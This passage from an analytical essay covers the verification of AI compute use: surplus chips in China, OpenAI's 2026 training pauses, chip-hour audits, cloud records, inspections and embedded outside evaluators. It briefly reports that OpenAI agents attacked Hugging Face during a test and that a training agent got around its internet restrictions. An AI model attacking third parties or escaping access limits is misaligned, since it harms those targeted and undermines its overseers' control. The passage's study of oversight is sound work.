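Webster adds that a government committed to a covert programme would conceal the evidence. This is true, but it means that missing evidence can't test the claim unless the observer can name something that would be hard to conceal. Electricity and heat are the best candidates. If the data centre drew 1 gigawatt and released all of its heat into lake water that warmed by 10 °C, the pumps would have to move about 24 tonnes of water every second, and the warm water would have to cool somewhere. The lake could blur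 the heat in a thermal image, as Webster says, but an observer could still look for a warm lake and for power lines and substations much larger than a headquarters needs. Finding neither would be evidence against a site of that size, but not against one of 10 megawatts.

The complex would also need a source of chips. Estimates of chip smuggling are high enough that China could have a large secret cluster, but they don't show that any of the chips are at this complex.

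### Idle data centres and a shortage of chips

China's ordinary AI data centres are the opposite case. The buildings and chips certainly exist, but many have been underused. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a study by the intelligence company Strider and the American policy organisation SCSP, compared the centres' capacity with the government's target of 105 × 10^18 FLOP/s of AI computing by 2025. It found more than 750 × 10^18 FLOP/s across 184 sites, about seven times the target. The study describes the expansion as a state-driven campaign for lasting strategic advantage, not a market trend.

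Most of the sevenfold surplus may come from Strider's decision to count announced sites as well as working ones. Of the 207 data centres it identified, 101 had only been announced. The study also gives official figures that suggest a shortfall. In June 2024 China had 246 × 10^18 FLOP/s of computing of every kind, and at the end of 2022 the share suited to AI was 22.8%. If that share had not changed, China had about 56 × 10^18 FLOP/s for AI, roughly half of the target. Even at the planned share of 35%, it would have had only 86 × 10^18, still below the target.

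Strider also found that at least 88 of 856 organisations involved in the data centres had ties to China's armed forces, its defence industry or organisations under American sanctions. These ties are a good reason to ask what the sites do, but they do not show who uses a particular cluster, since a builder or supplier with military customers may also have civilian ones.

The earlier reports of unused buildings, cheap land and resold electricity fit the evidence better than a single hidden programme does. Subsidies that Strider itself cites also help to explain the overbuilding. Shanghai subsidises computing for companies that train large models, and Hangzhou set aside 50 million yuan a year to help small firms buy it. Subsidies on this scale can encourage construction even if the central government has no secret use for the capacity.

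This innocent explanation has become less convincing. By December 2026 the largest Chinese companies were badly short of chips. According to Eastmoney's *算力告急！腾讯、阿里、字节、DeepSeek密集出招* (2026), Tencent's president said a lack of computing, rented or owned, would delay its next model, and the head of Alibaba expected the shortage to last two more years. An industry expert estimated that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented 60% to 70% of its computing. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese firms wanted far more than 5 million AI chips in a year when domestic factories would make about 3.5 million.

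In early 2025, AI chips were commonly idle for lack of customers. ByteDance now rents most of the computing capacity it uses, so an owner who still says it lacks customers needs to explain why. For example, its chips may be obsolete or its site may have poor data connections, and an outsider could check both.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Twice in 2026, OpenAI said it was doing less with its chips than usual. In August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its account, *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as evaluating them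 and running them with tools.

Capacity estimates could not have shown whether either statement was true, because OpenAI had the same chips in the same buildings before and during the pauses and could use them to serve customers or train smaller models. The run on hold was even harder to check, since neither a postponed run nor one that nobody ever scheduled leaves a trace.

Power data might have helped if OpenAI had left the chips idle. An idle A100 draws roughly a fifth of the power of a busy one. If a whole site had been training one model and then stopped, its consumption would have fallen by about three-quarters or more, which any meter would record. But if the paused work had occupied only a tenth of the chips at a site that normally draws 70% of its maximum power, consumption would have fallen to about 65%, within the 60–80% range that Epoch AI considers typical. If the chips had gone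 straight to serving customers, consumption might not have fallen at all.

A fast power meter outside the building could be used to look for the rhythm of training instead. If that rhythm had disappeared in September, it would have given some support to OpenAI's statement, though only for the sites with a meter. A continuing rhythm would have proved little, because the pause did not cover smaller models and training one can produce the same rhythm. The August pause would have been even harder to confirm, because reinforcement learning can look like serving customers.

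The announcements are weaker evidence of a pause because the chips can be reused. Outsiders could take a company's shutting down a tenth of its data centres as a sign that it was serious, because it would lose a great deal of money, but it loses much less by moving the chips to paying customers. OpenAI did give up research time, which matters in a close race, and it had little to gain from inventing the embarrassing incidents behind the pauses. Its statements are therefore credible, but they are still the only public evidence that the training stopped.

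### What settled each case

| Case | Apparent mismatch | What settled it, if anything | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's V3 | 2,048 chips reported, about 50,000 estimated | The definitions of the two figures | The size of the fleet |
| DeepSeek's V4 models | Banned chips alleged | Traces in the published model files, for the type of chip | Where the chips were and who owned them |
| Meta's order | Twice the chips its recommendation systems needed | Later events and Zuckerberg's account | How vague the intention was in 2022 |
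| Colossus 1 | Built for xAI, used by Anthropic | The companies' announcement | How Anthropic divides the chips |
| Chinese data centres | Seven times the official target | Separating working sites from announced ones, and reports from the sites | What each remaining site does |
| Complex near Beijing | None measured | Nothing | Whether it contains any AI chips |
| OpenAI's pauses | Training stopped, chips unchanged | Nothing independent | Whether all the training stopped |

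In these cases, a more accurate chip count would have settled only the size of DeepSeek's fleet. Reading DeepSeek's report carefully was enough to explain the difference between 2,048 and 50,000 chips. The Meta and Colossus 1 cases became clear only because the companies chose to explain them, as firms with investors and customers often do. A military command has neither, so observers may never get a similar explanation from Beijing.

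DePue's analysis is the only one that tested a disputed claim without help from the accused company or a government. This was possible because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download. The method does not work on private models, which by definition include undisclosed ones.

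## How an unexplained surplus can be investigated

An observer who finds a surplus but has no access to the developer's private models usually has to ask the developer what it is using the chips for. Many honest developers have a surplus, and asking takes little effort, so a surplus is more useful as a reason to ask than as evidence of guilt. But the answer is of little use unless somebody can check it, and most ways of checking require access that the developer or its government has to grant.

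### What there is to check

Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from nuclear inspections to divide the work. Somebody who wants to verify a developer's account, whom they call the verifier, has to establish:

- that the declared uses are as the developer describes them, so that its models really came from the stated training and have the properties it claims
- that known clusters have no undeclared uses
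- that no undeclared clusters exist

A developer that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest of these checks. Perfect accounts for one data centre are little help if the secret training happens in another. A developer could also combine small violations, taking some chip-hours from a declared site and the rest from a hidden one.

A surplus at a known site may be going to undeclared uses. The verifier also has to check the declared uses, because a developer can hide undeclared work by exaggerating how much computing its ordinary work takes.

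### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers", each a way to make these checks. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would make up for errors in any one of them.

| Layer | What it could reveal about a surplus | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | What each chip ran | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that one side may not trust |
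| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work adds up to the total | Needs a trusted place to re-run samples of the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Secret work that employees know about | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
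| Staff interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, and sometimes plans | Outsiders can seldom check the findings |

To clear itself, an honest developer needs positive evidence of what its chips did, which the three technical layers could supply. Whistleblower programmes are better at exposing wrongdoing than at ruling it out, since staff may stay silent out of loyalty. If the surplus chips are idle, investigators can learn what the directors intend to do with them only from people and documents.

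The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make much more progress. Their claim of six independent layers therefore describes what states could eventually build. Their working paper had not yet gone through formal peer review.

### Accounts of chip-hours

A developer can answer a question about surplus chips most directly by explaining how it used them. Scher and Thiergart propose that a data centre keep a register of the work its chips do. After the verifier has checked the register, the operator would try to show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

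A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation. If only one million chip-hours are unexplained, a run of that size could not have taken place there in that period. However, the verifier should allow for a skilled cheat, because at 60% utilisation the same run needs only 4.6 million chip-hours, and 8-bit arithmetic could reduce the number further.

The operator writes the register, so the verifier has to test it. One method is to pick samples of the recorded work at random, run them again elsewhere and compare the results. If a fraction f of the work is not what the register says, the chance that n samples include at least one false entry is

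1 − (1 − f)^n

The verifier needs far fewer samples to detect large violations than small ones. With 30 samples, it has a 96% chance of catching an operator that misdescribes a tenth of its work, but only a 26% chance if the operator misdescribes a hundredth. Raising the chance to 95% in the second case takes about 300 samples.

Re-running a job also shows how long it takes, which matters because an operator could describe a job truthfully but claim twice the chip-hours it needed. The operator might reply that its software is inefficient. Baker and colleagues list two open research problems here: estimating the best utilisation a given job could achieve, and detecting code and data designed to pass a partial re-run. The comparison of outputs also needs some tolerance, because even honest inference does not always give exactly the same output twice.

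The sampled work may include a secret model, so both sides have to trust the data centre where the work is re-run. Scher and Thiergart call such a data centre "a tall order".

A counter inside each chip would be simpler. According to Ansari, the H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and an operator could access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure governance features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. Until then, governments have no independent technical way to check the training computation that developers report.

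### Cloud companies' records

A developer that rents chips from a cloud company leaves a second set of records there. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could use data they mostly collect already to estimate how much computing a customer used and whether it was for training or inference. A provider would need the customer's code and data to find out what data a model learned from, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

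Ansari rates billing and usage records as ready to use now. They are valuable in an inquiry because the cloud company and the AI developer would have to forge them together, and the cloud company has little to gain. They are less valuable if the two belong to the same group, as at Google, and they don't exist for a developer that runs its own chips in its own building.

A customer can also divide its work among providers. Suppose each provider must raise a warning when a customer reaches half of a legal limit on computing. If a customer splits a run at the limit equally among five providers, each handles only a fifth of the limit and none raises a warning. To detect this, providers would have to combine their records under the customer's real identity. Ansari considers identity checks feasible in the near term but expects coordination between providers to be difficult.

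### Inspectors and employees

Inspectors could start work immediately if they were given access. Scher and Thiergart suggest that they count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. If a building that appears from outside to hold 50,000 chips actually holds 25,000, the count alone may remove the surplus, but it would not show what the chips compute. Inspectors could also ask to see the code briefly while they take power and chip readings. This would give them correctly labelled examples and make disguised training easier to recognise.

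Employees know things that an inspector cannot learn by counting hardware. The inspector can separately interview the engineers who schedule computing jobs and the researchers who request them, then compare their answers. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well and note that both have strong precedents.

The effectiveness of a whistleblower programme depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If 200 people know about a hidden project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. These figures are illustrative and assume that employees decide independently, whereas a careful organiser would choose loyal ones. Legal protection makes each person more likely to report, but it is hardest to provide when the state runs the project. Baker and colleagues treat protecting whistleblowers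 from state suppression as a separate design problem.

### An inquiry from start to finish

Suppose an operator has 20,000 H100s at one site and declares that it uses them only for inference. Its service needs about 10,000. The site has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. About 7.2 million of those are surplus, which is just enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

The verifier asks the operator to account for the month. The operator lists every chip once, by serial number, so that it cannot count the same chip toward two explanations.

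| Operator's answer | Chips | Chip-hours | Record that can confirm it | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 10,000 | 7.2 million | Usage logs and customers' payments | The records agree |
| Rented to another company | 4,000 | 2.9 million | The tenant's copies of the lease and invoices | The records agree |
| Idle reserve for busy hours | 3,000 | 2.2 million | Power readings for those racks | The chips are busy for ten hours every night |
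| Delivered but not installed | 2,000 | 1.4 million | The supplier's delivery notes and a count of the crates | The records agree |
| Awaiting repair | 1,000 | 0.7 million | The manufacturer's repair records | The records agree |

The lease shows who has the 4,000 chips but not what they are used for, so the tenant has to answer the same questions. Its records are also in order.

Only the reserve remains to be explained. Its 3,000 chips worked ten hours a night for 30 nights, or 900,000 chip-hours, which contradicts the operator's answer. The operator now says that its staff use the reserve at night to test models on stored questions. Model tests do appear in the log of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, but the operator controls the log and could have rewritten it, much as Iraq "recreated" its delivery documents.

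The verifier picks 30 of the 900,000 chip-hours at random and re-runs the work done in them. Sampling chip-hours rather than jobs gives larger jobs a greater chance of selection. Twenty-seven match the log. In the other three, the chips were changing a model's parameters, which is training. The operator says it was adapting a model for one customer, and the customer produces the contract and the finished model.

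Three of the 30 samples were training, so the best estimate is that training made up about 10% of the night work, though with so few samples the true share could be from 2% to 27%. Even 27% would be only about 240,000 chip-hours a month, and at that rate a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take more than two years.

The declaration was false because the site did some training, and the operator should correct it. But the records no longer leave enough unexplained computing for the large run that the surplus first suggested, at least at this site in this month. If the operator had refused to open the log, the verifier would still have had 900,000 unexplained chip-hours, an eighth of the original surplus. The payments, lease, delivery notes and repair records, which other companies could confirm, had already explained most of the rest.

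### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Almost nobody outside a developer can examine its job logs and question its engineers. The closest arrangement to this kind of access so far is embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about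 risk, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly.

The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers must therefore take much of the reasoning on trust. Even the people who saw the redacted evidence found much of it open to several plausible interpretations.

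METR has been willing to disagree with a company that gave it access. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey of model use cited in that section gave little evidence about the overall risk.

OpenAI's programme gives less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators on November 16. Depending on the assignment, they may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. If an employee who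 is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An outside researcher told NPR that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so. These rules would seriously hamper an inquiry into surplus chips, because the employee who knows about undeclared work may well not be on the approved list.

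Time is short as well. Apollo's team of six has four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of six weeks. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recalls that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

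None of the evaluators' published assignments seems to include accounting for all of a company's chips. They cover whether models behave as intended, whether safeguards work and how fast research is going. METR's team at Anthropic might be able to account for the chips with its current access, since a log of chip-hours need not reveal a model's architecture. But Anthropic says computing and training information is too commercially sensitive to publish, so the public might see only the conclusion.

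### Access and secrecy

Developers often have good reasons to protect the evidence that would settle a question about surplus chips. A competitor who read a company's complete job log could see which experiments the company tried, abandoned and expanded, and save months of research. A military log could reveal what the armed forces are preparing for, and a list of sites would show an enemy where to strike.

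Baker and colleagues, citing the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, observe that avoiding leaks that endanger security has been politically crucial in arms control, and avoiding leaks of trade secrets somewhat less so. Too little access lets violations go undetected, while enough access to detect them may give a rival an advantage. A state will agree to inspections only if some level of access avoids both problems. The range of acceptable access may be unusually narrow for AI, because a thief can steal a model by copying its parameters, whereas seeing a missile does not give an inspector possession of it.

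For the same reason, refusing to answer is weak evidence of guilt if the developer never agreed to inspections. An agreement can change this. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, and that AI rules could make refusal itself a breach.

Engineers have proposed ways for a verifier to learn what the surplus capacity is used for without seeing the operator's secrets. Confidential Computing, a feature of some current chips, can protect data while the chip processes it, and could restrict the chip to code that both the verifier and the operator have approved. The verifier would receive only the result of a test. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

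Another proposal is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the processor if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job and report only whether they match. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But the operator has to trust that the device will not leak the operator's secrets, and the verifier has to trust that the operator cannot falsify its reports, so neither will readily accept a device that the other side built. Ansari argues that the standard should be visible evidence of any tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than perfect protection.

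Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. This works for counting chips, but when the dispute is about what the chips compute, more access also exposes more confidential information.

A company could disclose less by letting an auditor read the full logs and publish only the month's chip-hours in a few categories, such as final training runs, experiments, serving customers and idle time. Those totals would reveal little about how the company builds its models, and Anthropic's share filing has already given investors a rough breakdown of its spending. Rival governments would find it harder to agree on an auditor, since each would have to show its military logs to someone the other side also trusts.
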